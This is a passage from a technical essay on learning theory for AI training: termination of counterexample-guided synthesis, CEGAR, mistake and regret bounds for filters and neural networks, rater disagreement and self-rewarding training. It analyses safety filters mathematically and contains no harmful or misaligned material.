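The first of Löding and colleagues' three recipes is to use a finite class. The second is to order the candidates so that only finitely many come before or tie with any given one, and always to propose an earliest candidate that fits. They call this an *Occam learner* because the order often runs from simple to complex, though the proof needs only the order. Since the target always fits, the synthesizer never proposes anything that comes after it, and it can't repeat any of the finitely many others. The synthesizer that ran forever broke this rule by putting infinitely many candidates ahead of "accept every length", and moving that candidate to the front fixes the problem.

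Their example is a class of intervals of whole numbers, in which either end may be infinite. They rank intervals by the largest absolute value of any finite endpoint. If the target is the interval from −2 to 5, 89 intervals rank no higher than it, including the target itself, so the checker can return at most 88 counterexamples. If the target has an endpoint at 1,000, the limit is about two million. Since the developer doesn't know the target, they know the loop will end but can't work out this limit in advance, much like with the cut-offs on an unlimited score in the previous section.

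Both of these recipes would work even with a checker that only answered yes or no. The third uses what the counterexamples contain. For the intervals, the synthesizer first proposes the empty interval, which forces the checker to reveal a number that belongs inside, say 3. From then on it proposes the *largest* interval that fits:

- It proposes all whole numbers, and the checker returns 40, which should be outside.
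- It proposes everything up to 39, and the checker returns −10.
- It proposes −9 to 39, and the checker returns 6.
- It proposes −9 to 5, and the checker returns −3.
- It proposes −2 to 5, and the checker accepts.

This loop must end because inclusion is a *well-quasi-order* on the intervals that contain 3: in any infinite sequence of them, some interval lies inside a later one. The later interval fits all the counterexamples stored when the synthesizer proposed the earlier one, so the synthesizer would not have proposed the earlier one, because it wasn't the largest available. Löding and colleagues knew of no existing synthesis method that worked this way. The method guarantees less about speed than the Occam learner does. The checker can start with a million instead of 40 and then come down one number at a time, so the number of counterexamples has no upper bound, even for a known target.

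### Whether some counterexamples are better than others

How soon the loop in the rounding example ended depended on which counterexample the checker returned, so a developer might hope to improve the loop by improving the checker. Jha and Seshia, in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) and again in their 2017 paper, asked whether a better checker can turn failure into success on an infinite class. In the 2017 paper's model, the synthesizer also receives a stream of positive examples that eventually includes everything the target accepts. A counterexample is something the candidate wrongly accepts. The synthesizer succeeds if it eventually settles on the right candidate for good, even if nobody can tell that it has.

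A *minimal* counterexample, the smallest in some fixed order, seems more useful than an arbitrary one because it implies that the candidate is right to accept every smaller item it accepts. In the 2014 paper's example, the target is the square with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the first candidate accepts every point with whole-number coordinates. A checker that returns points nearest the centre first could produce (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which determine all four sides. A checker that returns arbitrary counterexamples might start with (0, 1000).

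Minimal counterexamples may save a synthesizer a lot of time, but they don't let it learn any additional classes. Given an arbitrary counterexample at position $c$ in the order, the synthesizer can find the minimal one with at most $c$ extra queries by submitting each earlier instance as a candidate that accepts only that instance. This assumes that the checker will answer queries about these artificial candidates.

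Restricting the search for counterexamples can keep the synthesizer from finding the right rule. The rules "accept every length up to $n$" and "accept every length" are again an example. If the true limit is 5,000 and the checker only tries lengths up to 1,000, it never finds a counterexample to a candidate that accepts too much. The synthesizer then has only the positive examples, which aren't enough to choose between the rules. If it settles on "accept every length" after seeing lengths up to some $k$, it is wrong when $k$ is the limit, and if it never settles on that rule, it is wrong when there is no limit. With an unrestricted checker, the synthesizer can propose "accept every length", and if there is a limit, a counterexample shows it. The synthesizer can then use the largest positive example so far as its guess for the limit, which will eventually be right.

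The same class defeats a *history-bounded* checker, which returns only counterexamples smaller than some positive example already seen. Such a checker resembles a tester who runs a system no longer than its longest known good run. Here every wrongly accepted length is longer than every rightly accepted one, so this checker never returns anything. (The classes that Jha and Seshia use to prove these two failures are ones that a synthesizer could learn from positive examples alone, so they don't quite establish the point, but this class does.)

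Jha and Seshia also report that history-bounded counterexamples can *help* a synthesizer with limited memory. Whether this checker returns a counterexample depends on how large the past examples were, so the synthesizer can use its responses to recover examples it no longer stores. The advantage disappears with unlimited memory. It looks fragile even with limited memory, because the proof lets the synthesizer submit single values. If the synthesizer could do the same with an ordinary checker, it would only need to remember the largest example so far and could then test the smaller values one at a time.

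### How much a helpful checker could save

For a finite class, the remaining question is speed. The Littlestone dimension covers the case where an adversary chooses the examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the *teaching dimension*, the number of labelled instances a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest target in the class.

For the risk score with 1,024 cut-offs, the teacher needs only two instances, the highest score that the filter should allow and the next score up, which it should block. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the same figure for threshold rules in general. A hostile adversary could force ten corrections. For the lists of ten detectors, a helpful teacher doesn't reduce the worst case, because if all ten belong on the list, the teacher has to show a separate blocked request for each.

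CEGIS can finish with fewer examples than the teaching dimension, contrary to what Jha and Seshia argue, because the checker's acceptance also gives the synthesizer information. Their bound holds only if the examples alone must identify the target. For example, suppose "allow everything" is added to the 1,024 one-prompt rules. To teach it by examples alone, a teacher must show that each of the 1,024 prompts is harmless, so the teaching dimension is 1,024. But a synthesizer that starts with "allow everything" still needs at most one counterexample.

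Finding the most helpful counterexamples is also hard. Each one rules out some of the wrong candidates, and choosing the fewest that together rule out all of them is the set-cover problem. Jha and Seshia use this to prove that synthesis with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A developer should therefore plan for whatever counterexamples the checker produces.

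### When the counterexample is a false alarm

CEGIS changes the program, while a related loop called CEGAR changes only a simplified model of it. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes this method for verifying systems with far too many states to examine individually. CEGAR merges states into groups and checks the resulting *abstract model*. The model allows a step from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second, so it includes everything the real system can do and usually more. If the model has no path to an error, the system has none either. If the model has such a path, CEGAR replays it on the real system. The path is either a real bug or a false alarm that shows where the model is too coarse.

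Suppose a session counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 with each message and returns to 0 after 6, and the program crashes if the counter ever reads 5. The first model merges the values into "low" (0 to 3) and "high" (4 to 7). In this model the counter can go from low to high, and high includes 5, so the checker raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the model merged 5, which the counter never reaches, with 4. Splitting each group into even and odd values removes the false alarm. The counter starts at an even value, and even values now lead only to even values, so it can't reach 5 and the program is safe.

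If the system has finitely many states and every false alarm splits at least one group, the loop must end. Two groups covering eight values allow at most six splits before each value has its own group, and the model is then the system itself. With infinitely many states, the loop may run forever. If the counter can grow without end and any odd value causes a crash, a refinement method that separates 0 from the rest, then 2, then 4, and so on always leaves a group with both odd and even values, so it always gets another false alarm. Splitting the values into odd and even would end the loop in one step.

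For large systems, the finite limit on splits is too high to be useful. Clarke and colleagues tested their method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design could have up to $2^{500}$ states. Such a loop is practical only if it finds a proof after relatively few splits.

### A language model as the synthesizer

In classical CEGIS the synthesizer is usually a general-purpose solver, which returns only candidates that fit the store. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) replaced the solver with a language model. The task was to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `(ab|ac)*` describes all strings made of the blocks "ab" and "ac", in any order and number. A program can decide exactly whether two regular expressions describe the same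 set, so the checker in this experiment never accepts a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues used a simple pattern language over three letters and an extended one closer to what programmers write. They graded the targets mainly by how deeply the repetitions nest. The main experiments used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b under three conditions:

- The standard condition gave the model randomly chosen labelled strings, from 3 up to 3,000, and no counterexamples.
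- A second condition gave it counterexamples to its latest proposal, for up to 12 rounds.
- The agentic condition added reflection, in which the model explained what had gone wrong, and a repair loop, which sent faulty proposals back before they reached the next round.

| Hardest group | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
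| Extended patterns | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

For the simple patterns, successes rose from 2 in 63 runs to 24 in 63. (The paper also gives 63 runs for the extended group, but the percentages fit 54.) Counterexamples alone account for more than half of the rise in each group. The choice of model also matters a lot, since GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the hardest simple patterns in the agentic condition.

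The form of the counterexamples also affected success. Liu and colleagues grouped similar ones into a single pattern, so that `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings that differ only in the digit. For simple patterns with two levels of nesting, this raised success in the agentic condition from 47.6% to 85.7%, though each figure comes from only 21 runs.

The model sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted counterexamples already in its prompt. This result matters most for termination because it violates the *consistency* premise. The other premises can still hold, since the checker is exact and a length limit on the expressions makes the class finite. But if the synthesizer's proposals can contradict stored counterexamples, it can repeat a refuted candidate, and the limit of $|H|-1$ counterexamples no longer applies. In the rounding example, this would be like returning to $a=0$, $b=1$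 after a counterexample had established that length 1 must give 8. The 12-round cap ended every unsuccessful run, so the failures don't show that any particular run would have continued forever. A consistent synthesizer might also have needed more than 12 rounds.

The repair loop tests each proposal against all stored counterexamples and returns any failures to the model, allowing up to three repairs. For simple patterns, removing the loop lowered success from 100% to 85.7% with one level of nesting, from 85.7% to 66.7% with two, and from 76.2% to 66.7% with three. For the hardest extended patterns, removing it made no difference. When the repairs run out, the loop passes on the best proposal so far, even if it still contradicts a counterexample. The loop therefore makes it more likely that a proposal fits all the stored counterexamples, but doesn't guarantee it.

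A developer could restore the guarantee by not passing on any proposal that fails a stored counterexample. That test takes little compute, but the model might keep producing inconsistent proposals and never leave the repair loop. For a finite class, switching to exhaustive search after a fixed number of failed repairs would restore the guarantee, but only with the classical bound, and it would add the compute needed for the search.

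## Putting in the size of a neural network

The possible settings of a neural network also form a finite class, because a computer stores each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) in a fixed number of bits. With a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, there are $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ settings. If each setting gives one definite answer to every prompt, the settings are candidate rules just like the 1,024 lists of detectors, and the halving bound applies:

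$$M \le \log_2 |H| = 16 \times 10^{12} = 1.6 \times 10^{13}.$$

Making that many corrections would take about 44,000 years at a million a day. This limit applies to a learner that follows the majority of all the settings. Retraining that merely fits the corrections so far has only the much weaker bound $|H|-1$, a number with nearly five trillion digits.

The guarantee is true but useless for a network this size. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict that a developer will need 44,000 years of corrections. The limit is somewhat too high, partly because different settings can behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. But in a trillion-parameter network made of 100 layers of 100,000 neurons, accounting for these swaps lowers the bound by only about 150 million corrections, or one part in 100,000.

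Counting bits can also come close to the true worst case. For example, if a filter blocks a band of scores and the score has 65,535 possible values, the two ends of the band take up 32 bits. The formula from Daga and Ramu gives a worst case of exactly 30 mistakes. For a large network, the worst case is probably enormous too. If the network can memorize any pattern of allow and block decisions on a billion prompts, its VC dimension is at least a billion, so an adversary can force at least that many mistakes.

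A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but long answers don't raise the limit from the count above, since each setting still has only one behaviour. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves something similar for the Littlestone dimension. If each correction shows the whole correct output, the mistake bound is no higher than for predicting a single token. If it shows only the last token, the bound can grow with the length of the output, but at most logarithmically.

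### Updating fewer parameters

The simplest way to lower the bound is to freeze most of the network. If the staff adjust only 10 million parameters, the bound falls to $1.6 \times 10^8$, or 160 days at a million corrections a day. This holds only if they choose those parameters before the corrections start. If they can pick any 10 million of the trillion as they go, the bound rises by about $1.8 \times 10^8$, which more than doubles it.

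Adjusting at most 62 parameters would bring the bound below 1,000. Choosing among 1,024 finished models would bring it down to ten, however large each model is, because the bound depends only on the number of candidates. But the bound holds only if one of the candidates is right on every prompt, which becomes less likely with fewer candidates.

### Weighting the candidates in advance

Halving gives every setting the same vote, although the staff may have good reasons to favour some. Suppose they give each candidate $h$ a weight $p(h)$ before the first correction, with the weights adding up to 1. The learner gives the answer whose candidates have the most total weight, and drops every candidate that a correction refutes.

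Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, proves the halving bound by counting the surviving candidates, and the same proof works with weights in place of counts. If the answer with the most weight is wrong, the right answer had at most half of the remaining weight, so at least half disappears. After $M$ mistakes, at most $2^{-M}$ is left. The learner never drops the target $f$, so its weight is part of what is left:

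$$p(f) \le 2^{-M}, \quad\text{and hence}\quad M \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p(f)}.$$

With equal weights, this is the halving bound again. For the filter, suppose the staff think each detector has a one in ten chance of being on the target's list. If the list has two detectors, its weight is $0.1^2 \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.0043$, and the bound is seven instead of ten. If all ten detectors are on the list, its weight is $10^{-10}$ and the bound rises to 33.

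Weights can't help every candidate at once, because at most $2^k$ candidates can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. A developer who wants a limit of 1,000 corrections can therefore favour at most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ settings, and the target must be among them.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, might supply such weights. It clearly narrows the range of likely behaviours, since later training starts from a model that already answers many prompts well. One could quantify this by letting $p(h)$ be the probability that a run of the training pipeline, with all its randomness, ends in behaviour $h$. If one run in a million produced exactly the target behaviour, the bound would be 19 mistakes.

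The bound depends on how much weight the pipeline gives to a model that is exactly right, and that weight can be almost zero even when the pipeline produces models that are right on 99% of prompts. Suppose there are a billion prompts, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The fully correct model then has weight $0.99^{10^9}$, which gives a bound of about 14.5 million. If instead all the errors come from one fault, and the staff can list 1,024 equally likely faults, the bound is ten. So the bound depends heavily on whether the pretrained model's errors have a few common causes, which can't be determined from its average accuracy.

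The developer also can't find $p(f)$ by running the pipeline many times. A behaviour with probability $2^{-1000}$ won't appear, and if it did, the staff would need a perfect checker to recognize it. The proof also requires a weighted vote over all the candidates, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a single model. I think pretraining may work somewhat like a good prior, but it doesn't provide a value of $p(f)$ to put into the formula.

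### Keeping instances away from the boundary

Another way to lower the mistake bound is to restrict the instances. With a real-valued risk score, the adversary could keep bisecting forever by sending scores ever closer to the cut-off. Suppose instead that no score falls within 0.01 of the cut-off, a distance called the *margin*. A learner that always halves the range of possible cut-offs then makes at most five mistakes, because after five the remaining range is too narrow for another score to fit inside it.

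For rules with many inputs, the classic result concerns the perceptron. It represents an instance as a list of numbers $x$, scaled to have length at most 1, and the right answer as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The learner keeps a list of weights $w$, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. After a mistake it replaces $w$ with $w + yx$. Suppose that some target $u$ of length 1 gets every instance right with margin $\gamma$, meaning that $y(u \cdot x) \ge \gamma$. The proof, which Kakade gives in full, tracks two quantities:

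- Each mistake raises $u \cdot w$ by $y(u \cdot x)$, which is at least $\gamma$. After $M$ mistakes, $u \cdot w \ge M\gamma$.
- Each mistake changes $\|w\|^2$ by $2y(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2$. The first term is zero or negative, because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most 1. After $M$ mistakes, $\|w\| \le \sqrt{M}$.

Since $u$ has length 1, $u \cdot w$ can't exceed $\|w\|$. So $M\gamma \le \sqrt{M}$, and

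$$M \le \frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

With a margin of 0.01, the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes, even if the rule has a trillion weights. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer when there are 10,000 inputs or more. The adversary can send 10,000 requests, each activating a different input, and say that every answer is wrong. A target with weights of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ fits everything the adversary said, with a margin of exactly 0.01.

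With fewer inputs, halving can do better than the perceptron. Kakade rounds the target's weights to a grid fine enough that, given the margin, rounding doesn't change how any example is classified. This leaves a finite class. For a margin of 0.01 and 100 inputs, halving on this grid makes at most about 1,500 mistakes. For a million inputs, the bound rises to about 29 million, which is far worse than the perceptron's.

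Linear rules don't strictly need a margin if their inputs are discrete, as text is. For linear rules that read the last $d$ bits of a string, Doron-Arad and colleagues found that the best possible bound is proportional to $d^2$, whatever the length of the output.

A developer can use the perceptron bound by freezing a large model and training only one linear layer on top of it to allow or block requests. The margin must then hold for the numbers the frozen model passes to that layer.

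### What hidden layers change

Most networks have *hidden* layers between input and output, and the perceptron's proof doesn't apply to them. Without a margin, there may be no finite mistake bound even for a very small network with a hidden layer. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) proves this for networks with one input, four neurons in a hidden layer and one output neuron. All the neurons are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, or "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero. The output is a real number, and any prediction that isn't exactly equal to it counts as a mistake.

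Relaxing the requirement of exact equality a little wouldn't help. Four ReLUs can form a plateau that drops steeply from 1 to 0, so the adversary can play the same bisection game as with a real-valued cut-off. The right answer is always 0 or 1, and the adversary picks whichever is further from the prediction, so every error is at least one half. The proof does need weights of unlimited size to make the drop steep enough. A single neuron with $n$ inputs is much easier to learn. Geneson and colleagues showed that $n+1$ mistakes are enough, because each informative correction gives an exact linear equation in $n+1$ unknowns.

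*Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) strengthened the negative result by showing that if predictions must be exact, there is no finite mistake bound even with limited weights and only two hidden neurons. But limited weights also limit how steeply the output can change, so the errors the adversary can force must shrink. If the learner is scored by the sum of its squared errors, the total stays finite over any number of rounds. With $k$ hidden neurons, it is at most about $k^2$, up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of inputs. For deeper networks with $k$ neurons in each hidden layer, the bound is about $k^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers including the output layer. For two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, that is about a billion.

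A bound on total squared error also limits the number of wrong decisions, but only if the correct outputs stay some margin away from the decision threshold. Suppose the filter blocks a request when the network's output exceeds 0.5, and the correct output is always at least 0.1 away from 0.5. Each wrong decision then has a squared error of at least 0.01, so a total of $C$ allows at most $100C$ wrong decisions.

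The infinite bounds also depend on infinitely precise numbers. The four-neuron network has 13 parameters (eight weights and five biases). In 16-bit arithmetic they take up 208 bits, so the halving algorithm makes at most 208 mistakes. That guarantee is useful for a tiny network, but for a trillion parameters the same argument leads back to a bound of $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ mistakes.

### Margins inside a network

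In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) looked for bounds that don't depend on the number of parameters. They studied networks with *sign activations*, whose neurons output only $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which side of a boundary the input lies. The neurons in the first hidden layer divide the space of instances into regions, and the later layers assign an answer to each region.

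The *first-layer margin* $\gamma$ matters most. It is the smallest distance between any instance and any first-layer boundary of the target network. A learner has to find the relevant boundaries, making up to $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes on each by the perceptron bound, and then learn the answer for every region that contains instances. The margin limits the number of such regions. If there are at most $N$, Daniely and colleagues show that about $N/\gamma^2$ mistakes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that for some networks an adversary can force $N$ mistakes.

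$N$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the margin is 0.01. The largest cube that fits among instances of length at most 1 is 0.2 wide. Boundaries spaced 0.02 apart cut each of its 100 directions into ten slices, which makes $10^{100}$ cells, and the centre of each cell is 0.01 from the nearest boundary. The adversary can send the centres one after another and contradict every answer, forcing $10^{100}$ corrections, because some network with about a thousand neurons in its first layer fits any pattern of answers that results. A linear rule with the same margin would need at most 10,000 corrections.

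This construction gives exponential growth only if the margin is at most $1/(2\sqrt{d})$ for $d$ inputs, which is 0.05 for 100 inputs. It also needs an impractically large network, since the second layer may have one neuron for every cell whose answer is $+1$. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, a halving learner makes at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ mistakes, whatever the margin. The example shows that the first-layer margin alone cannot give a mistake bound of practical size.

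Daniely and colleagues therefore tried two stronger assumptions. In the first, the right answer depends on only $k$ unknown directions in the space of instances, and $k$ replaces $d$ in the bound. In the second, the margin holds for every neuron in every layer. A random sample of roughly $1/\gamma^4$ neurons gives the same result as a whole layer, so the learner can ignore the rest. Repeating this step for each layer makes the bound's exponent grow with depth. The table gives approximate limits for a yes-or-no answer, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

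| Assumption about the target network | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on 2 directions | $2 \times 10^4$ | $2 \times 10^8$ |
| Answer depends on 5 directions | $8 \times 10^7$ | $8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Margin at every neuron, 1 hidden layer | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Margin at every neuron, 2 hidden layers | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Margin at every neuron, 3 hidden layers | $10^{14}$ | $10^{28}$ |

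With three hidden layers, even a margin of 0.1 gives a worse bound than counting the bits of a trillion-parameter network. Daniely and colleagues don't know whether the exponential dependence on depth can be avoided. The figures also assume that the learner knows the margin. If it doesn't, Daniely and colleagues' method can raise the bound to its fourth power, so a bound of a million becomes $10^{24}$.

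Daniely and colleagues assume these margins and don't measure them in any trained network. They expect their results to extend to smoother activations that agree with the sign function outside the margin, but the developer would still need a value for $\gamma$. Measuring it in a deployed language model wouldn't be enough, because the theorems depend on the target network's margin on every prompt that will ever arrive. The developer has only the current model and the prompts collected so far, and an attacker who searches for borderline cases will tend to find prompts with smaller margins than the collected ones.

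## Checking whether any candidate is fully correct

Nearly all the bounds so far, from ten corrections for the filter to 16 trillion for a large network, assume that one candidate is right on every instance. That assumption fails when two requests look the same to the filter but need different answers. Suppose a million requests arrive, and on 40,000 of them only the pathogen detector fires. The filter should allow the 30,000 that students sent and block the 10,000 sent by people planning harm, but every list gives all 40,000 the same answer. The best list omits the pathogen detector, so it allows all 40,000. It is right on every other request, so it makes 10,000 mistakes in total, an error rate of 1%.

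### Discounting rules instead of eliminating them

Halving fails almost immediately on this example. One student's request eliminates the 512 lists that include the pathogen detector, and one attacker's request eliminates the 512 that don't. The version space is then empty, so there is no majority to follow.

The staff could start again with all 1,024 lists whenever this happens. Every list, including the best one, makes at least one mistake between restarts, so there can be at most 10,000 restarts. Halving makes at most 11 mistakes before each restart and at most ten after the last one, for a bound of 110,010 mistakes.

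The *weighted majority* algorithm, which Littlestone published with Manfred Warmuth in 1994, has a much better bound because it never eliminates a rule:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. The filter gives the answer that has more total weight behind it.
3. When the right answer arrives, the staff halve the weight of every rule that was wrong.

If the filter errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and that part shrinks by half. The total therefore falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After $M$ mistakes it is at most $|H|(3/4)^M$. A best rule with $k$ mistakes still has weight $(1/2)^k$, which is part of the total, so

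$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^k \le |H|\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \quad\text{and hence}\quad M \le \frac{k + \log_2|H|}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(k + \log_2|H|).$$

For the filter, this bound is $2.41 \times 10{,}010$, or about 24,100 mistakes. If one list had been right on everything, the protection would have raised the bound from halving's ten mistakes to 24. A smaller penalty works better when even the best rule errs often. If the staff cut the weight of each wrong rule by only 5%, the same proof gives a bound of about 20,500.

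No deterministic learner can do much better than that. An adversary can send 20,001 requests that set off only the pathogen detector and declare the filter wrong every time. Exactly one of "always block these" and "always allow these" is right on each request, so the better of the two makes at most 10,000 mistakes, while the filter makes 20,001. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that this factor of two applies to every class with at least two rules, and that only a randomized learner can remove it.

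A randomized filter blocks a request with a probability equal to the share of weight in favor of blocking. The worst case for the deterministic filter is an even split, where the adversary can make it err every time. The randomized filter errs on an even split only half the time, if the adversary fixes the right answer before the filter makes its random choice. With the 5% penalty, the bound on the expected number of mistakes is about 10,400.

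To choose a good penalty, the staff need to know roughly how often the best rule errs. If they know only that a million requests will come, a theorem in *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) still guarantees an expected total of at most about 11,900 mistakes.

A developer may have good reasons not to use a randomized filter. If the filter allows a dangerous request 10% of the time, an attacker who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. The condition on the adversary can also fail in AI training, where raters often see the model's response before they decide on the right answer.

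### What a regret bound promises

Regret, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule, is the usual score when no rule is fully correct. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, the number of mistakes then has no finite bound. For a finite class, their theorem limits the expected regret after $T$ requests to

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, T \ln|H|},$$

which is about 1,860 for the filter after a million requests.

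For an infinite class with a finite Littlestone dimension $L$, the learner builds a finite set of copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Each copy reverses its prediction on a chosen set of at most $L$ rounds and treats its own resulting answers as correct. If a rule in the class supplied the correct answers, the original algorithm would err on at most $L$ rounds, so the copy that reverses exactly those rounds gives the same answers as that rule. A randomized weighted vote over the copies therefore competes with every rule in the class. When the class is infinite and each rule blocks a single prompt, $L$ is 1, so a million requests require a million and one copies, and the regret is at most about 2,630.

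This construction left a gap between the upper bound of order $\sqrt{LT\ln T}$ and the lower bound of order $\sqrt{LT}$. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the logarithm from the upper bound. If $L$ is infinite, as it is for real-valued cut-offs, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of requests. Allowing the best rule to make errors therefore doesn't make any more classes learnable.

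*Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) extends the result beyond yes-or-no answers. It proves the same $\sqrt{LT}$ rate for any number of possible answers, even infinitely many, using a version of $L$ defined for more than two answers. For a model that writes its answer token by token and learns only whether the last token was right, Doron-Arad and colleagues show that the regret grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the answer's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would raise that bound by about 41%.

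Under all of these bounds, the *average* regret can go to zero while the failures continue. If the best list keeps erring on 1% of requests, the filter's expected error rate is at most 1.19% over a million requests and 1.006% over a billion. That is close to the best list's rate, but it still amounts to about ten million mistakes in the billion requests, and the mistakes continue for as long as the filter runs.

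A small violation of realizability does only a little damage, however. Ben-David and colleagues also have a bound that depends on the best rule's mistakes instead of the number of requests:

$$k + \sqrt{2k\ln|H|} + \ln|H|.$$

If the best list was wrong on 100 of the million requests, a learner given this limit would make at most about 144 mistakes on average. Filmus and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is $\sqrt{kL} + L$, up to a constant factor.

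A developer can try to reduce $k$ by enlarging the class, for example with rules that also look at the sender's account history. Suppose this halves the best rule's mistakes to 5,000. If the larger class has $2^{1000}$ rules, the bound falls from about 10,400 to 8,300, but if it has $2^{10{,}000}$ rules, the bound rises to about 20,300. If the class contained every setting of a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the first regret bound would fall to 1% of the number of prompts only after about 55 quadrillion labelled prompts, which would take about 150,000 years at a billion prompts a day.

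### Whether the target of AI training is realizable

A large network can represent far more behaviours than a list of ten detectors can, so limited capacity is probably not the main obstacle. The corrections may contradict each other, in which case no behaviour agrees with all of them.

Disagreement between raters is the easiest case to quantify. Suppose each correction comes from one rater drawn at random from a pool. If 30% of the pool would allow a request and 70% would block it, even the best rule contradicts 30% of the corrections on that request. The developer can estimate the overall effect by having two random raters independently label the same sample of requests. If a share $p$ of the pool holds the minority view on a request, two raters disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is between $p$ and $2p$. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore between half the disagreement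 rate and the full disagreement rate. If pairs of raters disagree on 10% of requests, no rule can match individual raters more than 95% of the time.

What the developer should do depends on why the raters disagree. If the minority are careless, the majority's answer can serve as the target, and the minority's labels are wrong corrections, which the theory handles separately. If one user wants blunt criticism and another wants tact, the right response depends on the user. Including the user's preferences in the instance could restore a single right answer, but would make the class to learn larger.

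A written specification can also be unrealizable because its own requirements conflict. Suppose a developer requires a model to follow the instructions of the business that deploys it and to be open with users, and a business instructs it to hide a fault in a product. If a user asks about the fault, no response satisfies both requirements. Ranking the requirements in a strict order removes the conflict, because the higher one always takes priority. But then the slightest concern under the higher requirement outweighs any loss under the lower one, which few developers would want. If developers ask for judgement in such cases instead, they again have to rely on raters who judge differently.

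The filter's 40,000 ambiguous requests illustrate the trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals. If all mistakes count equally, the best list allows all these requests, which results in 10,000 harmful answers. If the developer counts one harmful answer as more than three needless refusals, the best list blocks them all and turns away 30,000 students. Changing the weighting only trades one kind of error for the other. A better detector that sorted 90% of each group correctly would reduce the errors to 1,000 harmful answers and 3,000 needless refusals. But a detector that reads only the request can't distinguish a student from an attacker who types the same words.

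### A convergence theorem that assumes realizability

Some training methods avoid inconsistent raters by having the model grade its own responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such method. In each round, the model writes two responses to each of $n$ prompts. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training then shifts the model towards the higher-scoring responses while keeping it close to its previous version.

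The theorem explicitly assumes realizability: the best model for this objective must be in the class. It then limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After enough rounds, and leaving out logarithmic factors, that share is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n\,c}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely responses. The influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

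The assumption is fairly mild because it concerns only a sharpened version of the current model, not the behaviour the developer wants. The conclusion is limited for the same reason. Suppose the model allows a dangerous request with probability 60% and refuses it with probability 40%. In a simple setting of the method, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. After four rounds the model allows the request with probability 99.8%, and by the theorem's measure it has improved. Fu and colleagues present this stability as a safeguard against a model amplifying its own biases, but in this example the updates amplify the bias. The loop can still help a model whose most likely response is usually right, because the model will give that response more consistently.

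Long responses also require a very large number of examples. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%. With that value for $c$, and 0.1 for both $\gamma$ and $\delta$, lowering the limit to 10% of prompts would take about 38 billion examples per round.

### When a steady error rate is tolerable

If no candidate is fully correct, the developer has to decide whether to accept occasional failures indefinitely. According to one argument in AI alignment, these failures are acceptable when the stakes are *low*, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. The developer then only needs good average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The model may handle a new kind of request badly at first, but retraining on those requests corrects this before the losses add up. Developers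 therefore don't need to foresee every rare case, and their main remaining problem is finding a good training objective.

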